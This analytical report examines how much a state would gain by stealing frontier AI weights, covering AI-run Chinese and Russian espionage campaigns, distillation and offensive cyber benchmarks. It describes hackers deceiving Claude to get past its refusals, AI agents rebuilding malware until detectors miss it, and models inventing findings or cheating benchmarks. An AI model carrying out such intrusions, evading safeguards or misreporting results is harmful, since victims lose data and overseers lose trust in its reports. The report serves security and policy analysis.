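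Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported in February contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. An even split would give DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax 50 to 133 billion each. That is about 8 to 21 times the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI, a research group, estimated for the worked examples used to fine-tune DeepSeek's R1. CNAS overstated its own figures when it called the difference "orders of magnitude".

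Nobody outside the companies can measure how much distillation helped. According to CNAS, a proper test would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. CNAS argued that such capable firms would not have gone to this trouble without some benefit. Their effort is good evidence that they expected a gain, but not of how large the gain was. Cheung judged distillation important but not decisive in Chinese AI.

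Anthropic found that a model distilled from a frontier model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the exchanges harvested to train it contain little about either. It also noted that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to the distilled model.

Stolen weights would give a state the whole model, including abilities that nobody had thought to ask about. A distilled model can learn only what its size, its training data and its developer's chips allow, and the developer needs a good model of its own to start from. The weights would also make distillation more effective. A chat service returns the chosen words, whereas someone with the weights could train on the probability the model gave to every possible next word. They could also see the model's full reasoning, and no provider could ban them for sending too many queries.

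Distillation lets the developer choose the size of the finished model. Street cameras and small drones cannot hold a frontier model, so a state that stole one for use in them would still have to distil it.

### Data, integration, testing and chips

In November 2023 researchers at the Academy of Military Science listed obstacles to using generative AI for intelligence on foreign defence technology. Haver reported that they had too little specialist text to train on and found it difficult to train on state secrets. A stronger model would have eased the shortage of text, because it needs fewer examples and can often work from documents in the prompt. It would not have changed the secrecy rules or supplied fresh intelligence. A *PLA Daily* article of August 2024 stressed that large models cannot replace such intelligence.

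Many of the projects in the CSET study depended on connecting ships, aircraft, satellites and ground stations that use different hardware and message formats. Frontier models are good at writing software that converts between formats, so a stolen model might have helped most with this work. But the PLA would still have needed access to every system and people who knew how each one behaved.

Problems with testing are harder to fix with a better model. Haver thought the results would depend on whether the PLA judged its experiments accurately, because it could otherwise adopt tools that don't work or abandon ones that do. PLA researchers warned in February 2024 that the weaknesses of ChatGPT-like tools in command systems could have catastrophic consequences. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but officers may also check it less. Researchers at a Chinese police university worried that ChatGPT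 would bring "Western capitalist values" into intelligence work. A stolen American model would raise the same worry, and testers would also have to look for any hidden behaviour its developer had trained into it.

Running a stolen frontier model would have made any shortage of chips worse. Reuters found 35 patent applications from military-linked universities that mentioned Nvidia's A100 chip, which the United States has barred from export to China since 2022, and 15 that mentioned Huawei's Ascend chips. Zhu Qichao, a senior colonel at the National University of Defense Technology, told Reuters that American restrictions had affected its AI research "to some degree". Nvidia's spokesman said China had more than enough domestic chips for all its military applications, though Nvidia has an interest in looser export rules. ChatBIT, with 13 billion weights, needed one graphics card, whereas a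 frontier model can need a rack of the best chips for every copy. A headquarters could provide that for a few hundred analysts, but a vehicle like the P60 would still have to carry a small model.

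## Two state hacking campaigns run with Claude

Most of the Chinese military projects were prototypes or purchase requests, so they are weak evidence of what a stronger model would have added. Espionage is better evidence because state hackers have used a frontier model, Claude, against real targets. Anthropic has described two such campaigns in detail, one Chinese and one Russian. Both groups used Claude through hosted access.

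### The Chinese campaign of September 2025

Anthropic detected the first campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002 (*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025). The group targeted roughly 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

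The hackers built a software framework that assigned jobs to several copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and tracked progress against each target. After a person picked a target, Claude mapped its network, looked for weaknesses and prepared the attack. After a break-in, Claude collected passwords, moved on to other machines and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. It also kept notes that let another operator take over. Anthropic had evidence that the group later passed its access to other teams for longer-term spying.

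Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing to exploit it, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes deciding what to take. Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. They chose the targets, approved each move from reconnaissance to attack, authorised the use of stolen passwords and decided which data to copy.

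Those percentages leave out the work of building the framework. In an interview for CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein of Anthropic said that people had done this work and that it was the hardest part of the system. He thought the campaign would have taken a team of about ten without the framework.

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a secret discovery. The operators had to check its results, which offset some of the labour it saved. These errors might explain the small number of successes, as Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne suggested (Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*), but nobody knows how many of the same 30 organisations a human team would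 have broken into.

### Doubts about the first case

Murray and others also complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the traces, such as server addresses, that let other organisations check whether the same hackers have attacked them. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, added that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". Anthropic had reported that the group relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source tools. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign, but wrote that outsiders still couldn't tell which tasks AI had sped up and which standard tools could have done.

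Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but did not want to release them publicly. Everyone else therefore cannot check the account. As evidence for the attribution to China, Klein cited overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese groups, and targets that would interest the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was more evidence that Anthropic could not disclose. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation that catalogues hacking campaigns, lists the group more cautiously as having a "likely China nexus".

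The objection about ordinary tools is weaker. In *AI-Powered Espionage Will Favor China*, Tom Uren (2025), who writes a security newsletter, argued that the innovation was the framework and that the campaign looked more like a research project than a regular intelligence operation. Anthropic's later data fit this view. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking over a year. GTG-1002 used 30 catalogued techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts, but got the maximum risk score because it had Claude carry an attack through many stages in a row. However, the scoring method is Anthropic's own, and it leaves Easterly's question open. The closest thing to a measure of uplift is still Klein's estimate of ten people.

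Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, asked why Chinese state hackers would use an American model, whose developer was likely to notice them, when they had private models available. Saade concluded that they wanted to be noticed, perhaps to send Washington a message. The second campaign makes this explanation less convincing, because a Russian intelligence service with strong reasons to stay hidden also chose Claude.

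### The Russian campaign of 2026

Anthropic calls the second group GTG-20006 and links it to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that the American and British governments attribute to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. Anthropic found more than 20 organisations in the group's plans and live operations. They included ministries, defence and intelligence bodies, embassies, think tanks and arms companies, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

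The evidence is better than in the Chinese case because other companies saw the attacks from the victims' side. Microsoft (2026) described part of the campaign six weeks before Anthropic did. It attributed the activity to a branch of Midnight Blizzard and observed AI supporting "a significant portion" of the operations. The two accounts are not fully independent, since Microsoft thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for their help. Anthropic also published indicators of compromise this time, but Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, pointed out that it did not publish the overall scale of the misuse it detects. Reuters (2026), in *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, reported that the Russian embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

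GTG-20006 used AI throughout its campaign. Claude helped draw up target lists, send phishing messages (which trick people into giving up access), carry out parts of the break-ins and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. The human operator intervened mainly to refine the instructions for these tasks.

The most novel part was how GTG-20006 handled malware. When a security company learns to recognise a spying program, the hackers normally have to rewrite it, which takes time. GTG-20006 had AI agents watch for security products flagging its programs, then modify and rebuild each flagged program until it was no longer detected. Anthropic concluded that, "at least in theory", skilled attackers could now get past such detections faster than defenders could produce them.

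The group copied email from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute. It also took the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and the complete software kit for a drone vision system. After several days of analysis, it worked out the system's design, its parts and suppliers, and details of an unannounced product. It also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government technology authority.

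How much of this the group owed to Claude is hard to say. Midnight Blizzard is an experienced espionage group, and Microsoft judged that one of the group's main phishing techniques was not fundamentally new, having seen the group use it since August 2024. Claude probably helped the group work faster and run more operations at once, but Anthropic gave no figure for how much it helped.

### What a stolen copy would have changed

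With a stolen copy of Claude, both groups would still have had to build their frameworks, and they would also have needed engineers to keep the model running. But they could have rehearsed attacks on practice networks without an American company watching.

GTG-1002 had to mislead Claude about the purpose of the work. The deception worked, so Claude's refusals took some effort to get around but did not stop the group. It may also have made Claude less effective, because Claude carried out its tasks without knowing the whole plan. The group could have told the plan to a copy with its refusals trained away, and that copy might have made better choices about what to try next.

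Refusals probably matter more for stronger models. All the hacking Anthropic described in September 2026 used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. It found none on Fable or Mythos, its strongest models, and said safeguards greatly reduced those models' ability to do harmful hacking. Mythos Preview could already find and exploit flaws at a level approaching the most skilled human researchers, according to Guru and colleagues. Someone who stole Mythos would therefore gain hacking ability they couldn't easily get as a customer, while stealing Opus would mostly have meant that GTG-1002 didn't need to lie to the model.

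A stolen copy of Claude would have made the same mistakes, such as reporting passwords that didn't work, and a person would still have had to check its findings. An agency with its own copy could fine-tune it on records of which findings had proved true, though GTG-1002's few successes would have provided little training data.

The victims' defenders would have seen much the same activity during the break-ins whoever was running the model. The security company ReliaQuest reported on part of the Russian campaign, which reached travellers through hotel Wi-Fi, before Anthropic published anything about it.

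If the Russian group had used its own copy of Claude, the biggest change would have come after it stole the data. Anthropic could see which files the group had taken from the drone industry and what it had learned from them. Otherwise, the drone maker might have discovered that someone had copied its software, but probably not that the hackers had identified its suppliers and an unannounced product.

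Anthropic also could not have banned the hackers from using a stolen copy. Closing GTG-1002's accounts could not remove the access to victims' networks that the hackers had already passed to other teams, and they could have connected their framework to another model. The ban probably slowed the hackers and made their work somewhat worse, though how much depends on how well the replacement model worked.

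### Detection and punishment

A provider's logs contain clues that victims rarely see, such as the operators' working hours, language and instructions to the model. Anthropic could tell that one GTG-20006 operator was a Russian speaker who used the handle "JackPoterz". If the group had run its own copy of Claude, investigators would have had to rely on its malware, servers and choice of targets.

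AI is also making malware less useful as a clue. The security company Bitdefender found seven families of spyware that a single group, probably Chinese, had used against governments in Central Asia. They were written in several programming languages, and the code showed signs of AI assistance. Uren (2026) explains in *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting* that this variety makes it harder to connect attacks to one another. Uren also thinks public exposure would now set such a group back less, because it can replace its tools faster.

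Kang Lee of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, argued in September 2026 that the move to Chinese and self-run models is making Chinese attacks harder to detect and punish (Lee (2026), in *Dark models*). Anthropic and OpenAI look for hackers among their users and publish what they find, while the companies behind Chinese models do not report such incidents. In July, AI agents mapped 21 Taiwanese government systems over four days, compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The Israeli firm Dream, which described the attack, could not determine which model the hackers had used. Lee contrasted this with an older Chinese scanning operation built by human engineers. The American government seized that operation's internet domains in August, but no court order can seize a model that runs on a server in China.

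Lee's cases support the point about punishment better than the point about detection. Dream uncovered the Taiwanese intrusion, and the Taiwanese firm TeamT5 obtained scripts and logs from other Chinese groups that used DeepSeek. But investigators lose the help of a company that can notice an attack early, warn the victim and cut off the model. Chinese hackers who use DeepSeek already escape this, so a stolen Claude would give them only a stronger model.

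Avoiding American providers does not prevent careless mistakes. A lone hacker in Zhuhai, in southern China, used DeepSeek to run an agent that accidentally put the whole working directory on the open internet. That exposed the target lists, tools and logs to researchers at Palo Alto Networks, an American security company. A stolen model could make the same kind of mistake.

### The cost of running a model, and what small groups do without theft

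TeamT5 estimates that state-linked Chinese groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and malware development, according to *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, a syndicated news story on NDTV. The groups favoured DeepSeek because it was cheap to run and had weak safeguards. Researchers had seen no attacks that used Moonshot's stronger Kimi K3, which they thought was too expensive for hackers. A stolen frontier model might well be too expensive for them too.

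The uneven pattern of work makes this worse. At its peak GTG-1002 sent Claude thousands of requests, often several a second, then stopped for the weekend. A customer pays only for the requests, but someone who runs the model needs enough chips for the busiest hour. An intelligence service could share those chips among many operations, while a contractor probably could not. The same news story described a Chinese start-up of about ten people that sold hacking software to at least four groups for $44,500 to $74,000. To be useful to firms like this, a stolen model would have to run as a shared service, and each new user would make the theft more likely to be exposed.

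Hackers have found that they can get computing power more cheaply by stealing other people's access to a model. Anthropic described a hacktivist who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use Claude. The customers paid for the usage, and the activity initially appeared in the logs as theirs. Stolen keys give a hacker a frontier model, free computing power to run it and some cover, but only until someone notices the theft.

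Many small operators simply rent access to models. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a young man in Addis Ababa with little skill who used Claude and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. The two models flagged his requests only ten times in more than 1,000 sessions. The table compares him and some other small actors with the two state groups.

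| Who | Model | Targets | Confirmed results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, Chinese state group | Claude | About 30 organisations | A handful of break-ins |
| GTG-20006, Russian-linked group | Claude | More than 20 organisations | Mail from at least eight organisations, drone software, identity records |
| Chinese-speaking group in Changsha that included two undergraduates | Claude | About 50 organisations | Student and citizen records; several previously unknown flaws in a security product |
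| French-speaking hacktivist | Claude, on stolen keys | European parties, media and think tanks | About 140,000 records, including people's political opinions |
| Man in Addis Ababa | Claude and GPT-5.2 | Companies | At least 14 break-ins |
| Hacker in Zhuhai | DeepSeek | Over 460 targets, including those attacked by hand | No full break-in by the agent; the confirmed thefts were manual |

The counts are not directly comparable, since a defence ministry mailbox is more valuable to a spy than a shop's customer list and much harder to reach. But they show that attackers without state backing can now run attacks on dozens of organisations. Guru and colleagues found that the share of banned accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 to 56 per cent between the first and second halves of the year they studied, though they said better detection might explain part of the rise.

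Uren thought the man in Addis Ababa could now do as well with a model running on his own computer, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3.6. The Zhuhai case is some evidence against this. The agent chose targets and tried to break in without help, but every attempt failed, and all the confirmed results came from attacks the hacker ran by hand. However, Palo Alto Networks judged that the agent had failed narrowly, because of how its targets happened to be configured. The hacker had also tried American models. OpenAI refused some of the requests and disabled an account it believed belonged to the campaign.

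For ordinary break-ins, a stolen model would add little to what a state can rent or download. It could matter more against well-defended targets, where Claude's errors have serious consequences. Uren expected automated hacking to suit countries such as China and North Korea, which attack many organisations and can tolerate failing at most of them. Western agencies, which focus on fewer, harder targets, would have more to lose if an agent's mistake exposed them.

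### The American exploits that others reused

Hackers have already stolen and reused another kind of American offensive capability. Starting in summer 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked hacking tools from the Equation Group, widely believed to be an NSA unit, with the best-known batch released in April 2017. Other attackers used some of the tools in WannaCry and NotPetya, two global outbreaks that caused billions of dollars in damage, according to Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019).

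Some had reached China earlier. Itkin and Cohen (2021), in *The Story of Jian*, a study for the Israeli security company Check Point, found that a tool the Chinese group APT31 had used to take full control of Windows computers was a copy of an Equation Group exploit. APT31 had rebuilt it from the original files in 2014, more than two years before the leak, and used it from at least 2015 until Microsoft fixed the flaw in March 2017. The American defence company Lockheed Martin had reported the tool to Microsoft, which suggests that APT31 may have used it against an American target.

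The public learned where the tool came from only in 2021, about seven years after APT31 copied it. A stolen model could stay hidden longer because its weights never have to leave the thief's own machines. An exploit has to run on the victim's computer, where defenders can capture it. Check Point's *Jian* gives this as one explanation of how APT31 got the original, perhaps during an American attack on a Chinese network.

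A stolen model would also keep working after it was discovered. Microsoft's fix protected every computer that installed it, but fixing one flaw would not stop people from using the model to find others. However, the leaked exploits ran on ordinary computers, so criminals everywhere could use them, whereas only people with a rack of expensive chips could run a leaked frontier model at full size.

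## Claude Mythos and Kimi K3: how much hacking ability a theft would add

A stolen model's ability to keep producing new exploits gives a thief little advantage if a free model can produce them too. One way to judge the advantage is to compare Claude Mythos, which Anthropic withholds from the general public, with Kimi K3, which anyone can download. The gap in hacking ability was wide in July 2026, but by October a newer Chinese model had closed part of it.

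### Why Anthropic restricts Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, described it as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. Anthropic expected other models to acquire this ability, so it gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders first, through its Project Glasswing programme. Those defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software.

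The latest version, Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anthropic sells Fable to everyone because it has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, while organisations that want Mythos for security or biomedical work have to apply. A thief who copied Fable's weights and trained away its refusals would therefore probably have the equivalent of Mythos.

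In June 2026 the US Commerce Department also restricted these models, requiring Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced ones to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026), including customers in allied countries.

### Finding flaws

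A hacker who wants to get into well-protected software has to find a flaw and then build an exploit that uses it. Mythos seems to add much less to finding flaws than to building exploits.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected the public evidence on Mythos Preview in June. Across 21 large organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. Some of that rise may reflect more searching rather than greater ability, because Anthropic had also offered Glasswing up to $100 million in free use of its models, and more searching finds more flaws whatever the model. AISLE, a start-up, claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

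The heavily audited code library curl was a harder test because its maintainers had reportedly already scanned it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools.

Epoch AI concluded that older models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. Those improvements would still be useful to a spy agency. The Chinese group that used Claude in 2025 had to check its results because Claude had overstated or invented some of them, and a model that can build an exploit can use it to confirm that a flaw is real.

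### Building exploits and crossing a network

ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, tests the second job. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model gets a description of each flaw. Its score rises with each stage it reaches toward running code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome.

Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gave this test to Kimi K3 before Moonshot published the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported a score of 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model. ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*, an automated summary of a newspaper report, put the average for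 the top American models at 76.2 per cent.

These percentages count stages, so they include partial progress. Neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2 finished an exploit, whereas the strongest American models finished 20 of 41 on average. The number of finished exploits is a better guide to how useful a model is to an attacker, who gains nothing from a partial one.

The two institutes also ran "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

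| Model | ExploitBench score | Exploits finished, of 41 | Average step reached, of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 24% | 0 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 32% | 0 | 17 |
| Strongest closed American models | About 76% | 20 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 got all the way through the network once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so six and seven times. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access.

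The testers had switched off the closed models' server-side safeguards. Woodward and Rogoyski listed this as a caveat, because ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on. But it is the right way to test what a thief could do, because a thief would not face those safeguards either.

The published results on Mythos itself point the same way. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview completed AISI's second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, when every other model had failed. Mythos 5, released in June, completed 36.7 per cent of runs on a set of simulated attacks built by the security company Irregular, compared with 29.2 per cent for Mythos Preview and 16.6 per cent for Opus 4.8, which is on general sale. Anthropic has reported that Mythos 5.2 is better still at finding flaws (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer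 Sandbox Escapes*).

### What the tests leave out

ExploitBench gives the model a flaw to exploit, so it doesn't test whether the model can find one. It also covers only one piece of software, and an attacker who completes the final stage is still inside the browser's sandbox and must do more work to reach the rest of the computer.

"The Last Ones" starts with the attacker already inside the network, and its designers built in a path to the goal, which a real network may not have. It has no defenders or security software, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. These omissions matter more to spies than to criminals, because a spy usually wants to stay in a network for months. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a March 2026 assessment by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that attacks by the models of the time were noisy and fairly easy to detect.

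The tests don't cover choosing targets, which depends on knowing what a government wants to learn and which organisation has that information. People chose the targets in the Chinese campaign run with Claude.

Scores can also mislead when models cheat. Irregular found that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, had cheated to get some of its correct answers (Pogorelec 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*).

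### How far behind the free models are

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, a month after Kimi K3. By Z.ai's figures, it scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0 per cent for Mythos 5. In a six-hour test on ExploitGym, a larger set of exploit-building tasks, it completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247 (eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*).

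GLM-5.3 also narrowly beat Mythos 5 on CyberGym, by 84.5 to 83.8 per cent. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) featured the result prominently. CyberGym gives the model a description of each flaw and only requires it to make the program crash, although press reports described it as a test of finding flaws. Epoch AI considered the benchmark essentially saturated, meaning the best models already score about as high as the test allows, so a lead of less than one point means very little.

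Fasano and colleagues wrote that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits by itself, and that simple techniques bypassed its safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in publicising weak safeguards. But CAISI, which doesn't sell AI models, rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

On 16 October Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by six to seven months on cyber tasks. The estimate rests on Epoch AI's Cyber ECI, an index that combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit-building, into one score for each model. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model in October, scored 160. The best closed models in March and April, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, had scored 157 and 162. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warned that some of the scores come from only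 a few tests.

This method counts back from October, although GLM-5.3 had been out since August. Counting between release dates gives a lag of about four to five months. AISI compared release dates in July and found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models released four to seven months before them, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). By either method, the lag looks somewhat longer than the about three months that Raschka (2026) calculated for general ability in early December (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*).

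An average lag understates what a thief would get from an unusually strong model. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend when it appeared, with a margin of error from three to thirteen months. It scored 165 on the index, which GLM-5.3 still had not matched six months after Mythos Preview's release. A state that had stolen Mythos Preview in April would have been ahead of anything it could download for at least those six months. By the end of that period, though, closed models on sale had passed Mythos Preview, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scoring 171.

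### Why a few months can matter

A hacker can use a model with a six-month lead to gain an advantage that outlasts the lead, whereas in most other uses the lead gives six months of slightly better work.

Someone who finds an unknown flaw can keep using it until someone else finds it and the software's maker fixes it. APT31 used its copied American exploit for about two years. A fix also does not remove intruders who are already inside, and by then they may have collected passwords or set up another way back in. The Chinese group that used Claude passed its access to other teams, which would not have needed Claude to keep reading the victims' files.

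Attackers have less time to exploit known flaws. Most attacks use flaws that the software's maker has fixed but the victim hasn't yet patched, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Patching is slow because IT teams often have to test an update first and may have to shut systems down to install it. Companies took a median of 43 days to patch critical flaws in 2025, up from 32 the year before (Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026)). A six-month lead is more than four times the 2025 median.

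A published fix can show an attacker where the flaw was. Working that out used to take rare expertise, but Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes and 8 of 21 Windows fixes. Each Windows exploit took under six hours. Anthropic's public models could do some of this with their safeguards off, but they succeeded less often.

GLM-5.3 can also turn published security fixes into working attacks. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave it fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to Firefox users. It produced a working attack on all six versions tested, within 48 hours and for about $1,000 of computing each. A stolen Mythos would therefore save a state perhaps a day against Firefox. It might add more against Chrome, where GLM-5.3 failed despite about $100,000 of computing, though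 the researchers warned that better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might also succeed.

### Defenders have the same model

The owner of a stolen model can still use it. The companies in Glasswing had Mythos Preview from April, and a thief could not have had it much sooner. A software company and a spy agency that run the same model on the same program will tend to find the same flaws, and the company can fix them. The agency would probably do better with programs that no defender has scanned, such as a ministry's in-house database or old equipment whose maker has gone out of business.

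The flaws a thief finds also become less useful as other people find them. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, it published a list of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. By October, many people may be able to find flaws that only Mythos could find in April, so a stock of secret flaws probably loses value faster than it used to.

Early access only helps defenders who finish in time. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, put this into a mathematical model. A developer gives a new model to selected defenders first and releases it to everyone after a window of length τ. The defenders get a real head start only if they put protection in place before the window closes and before a capable adversary obtains an equivalent model, whether by theft, distillation or building its own. Commey assumes that defenders finish at a constant rate μ and adversaries succeed at a constant rate λ. The probability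 of a real head start is then

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

Suppose the window is six months and defenders take three months on average, so that μ is 4 per year. With Commey's baseline for adversaries, λ = 0.95 per year or an average wait of about a year, the probability that defenders finish in time is 74 per cent. If spies take three months on average to steal the model, it falls to 49 per cent. If they steal it on the day defenders receive it, defenders have no head start. The inputs are illustrative and the constant rates are a simplification, but the calculation shows that theft does harm partly by shortening the time defenders have.

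Commey argues more broadly that withholding a model delays only those who cannot find a substitute. If spies find substitutes faster than ordinary defenders do, restricting a model may hold back the defenders more. Commey does not conclude that developers should publish everything, because publication also arms opportunists who would never have found a substitute.

Defenders were already struggling to keep up in 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski thought AI might be finding flaws faster than organisations could fix them. In October a rush of critical flaws became known as "Black October", and incident responders were reportedly overstretched. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) read the strain as a sign that the system was working, since it meant more people were patching. But while the backlog lasts, a thief can exploit flaws that defenders have found but not yet fixed.

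### Strong services and weak ones

In June, Uren argued that open-weight models had made the debate over restricting Mythos moot. That was already true for badly defended networks, but it was too strong as a general claim because GLM-5.2 could not then complete a single exploit on ExploitBench. How much the gap between Mythos and open-weight models would matter to a state depends on whom it wants to spy on and the people it already employs.

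A strong service, such as the agency behind the Equation Group's tools, has experts who could build many of these exploits themselves. A stolen Mythos would mostly let the service attempt more of them at once, and the gain could be large because such services never have enough experts. With enough chips, the service could run a hundred copies on a hundred programs overnight and have its experts look only at the promising results. It also has the other things an operation needs, including secure servers, people who know how to stay hidden and analysts who know which accounts are worth reading.

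A weaker service may have nobody who can build an exploit for a modern browser, so a theft would give it new skills. But a downloaded model already does much of what it needs. Woodward and Rogoyski observed that the AI-run campaigns seen so far relied on familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords, and GLM-5.3 is probably good enough for those. Mythos would help more against a target that keeps its software up to date, but the service would still need people to set the model up. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 on their Firefox work, including building a realistic test environment, before attacks became cheap to repeat.

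Weaker services are also the least likely to steal the weights, going by RAND's ranking of attackers. They would probably have to get a copy from a stronger state, which might refuse for fear that the recipient would use the model against it.

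## Sorting intercepts and stolen records with language models

Intelligence services collect far more intercepts and stolen records than their analysts can read, and language models can do much of this reading. Ordinary models already do it fairly well, so a stolen frontier model would help less with this than with building exploits.

### More material than analysts can read

The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, intercepts foreign communications. In August 2013, after leaks about its programmes, it published a paper to correct what it considered inaccurate reporting. According to Dark Reading's *NSA: We Touch Only 1.6% Of Internet Traffic*, the agency reviewed only 0.025 per cent of the traffic it touched each day, or about 7,250 gigabytes. The NSA had a reason to publish a small number because it wanted to reassure the public, and "review" may often have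 meant a check by software. But a gigabyte of plain English text holds over 150 million words, so analysts could have read only a small fraction of even the reviewed traffic.

Services also hold stolen records. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps files on federal employees, concluded that hackers had taken background-check data on 21.5 million people. Most had applied for a background check, and the rest were mainly applicants' spouses and partners. The Center for Homeland Defense and Security's *OPM Data Breach* quotes the agency as saying that some records included findings from interviews and about 1.1 million included fingerprints.

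More recently, a Chinese state-backed group known as Salt Typhoon broke into telephone companies. Axios' *China's hacking machine wants your data and knows how to get it* (2025) cited an FBI warning that the campaign had reached 600 companies in 80 countries. Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom hackers likely holding stolen data 'in perpetuity' for later attempts* (2026) quotes FBI cyber official Michael Machtinger as saying that the group had stolen information directly from well over a million Americans. Machtinger presumed that China would keep the data indefinitely and combine it with everything else it had stolen, but said the FBI did not know exactly what China meant to do with it.

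Chinese analysts have probably examined some of these records already. Foreign Policy's *China Used Stolen Data to Expose CIA Operatives in Africa and Europe* reported that American officials believed Chinese operatives had combed stolen personnel and other records to identify undercover CIA officers. The Business Standard's *Tech giants are giving China a vital edge in espionage*, a reprint of a 2020 Foreign Policy article, reported that China's spy services ordered private technology companies to process stolen data, including the OPM files. An American official said that preparing the same files for analysis "took us forever". These accounts rest mostly on unnamed officials. The work they describe does not need a language model, because a database can match the names in a personnel file against the names on a flight. The records still unread are more likely to be free text, such as the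 notes of an investigator's interview with somebody's neighbour.

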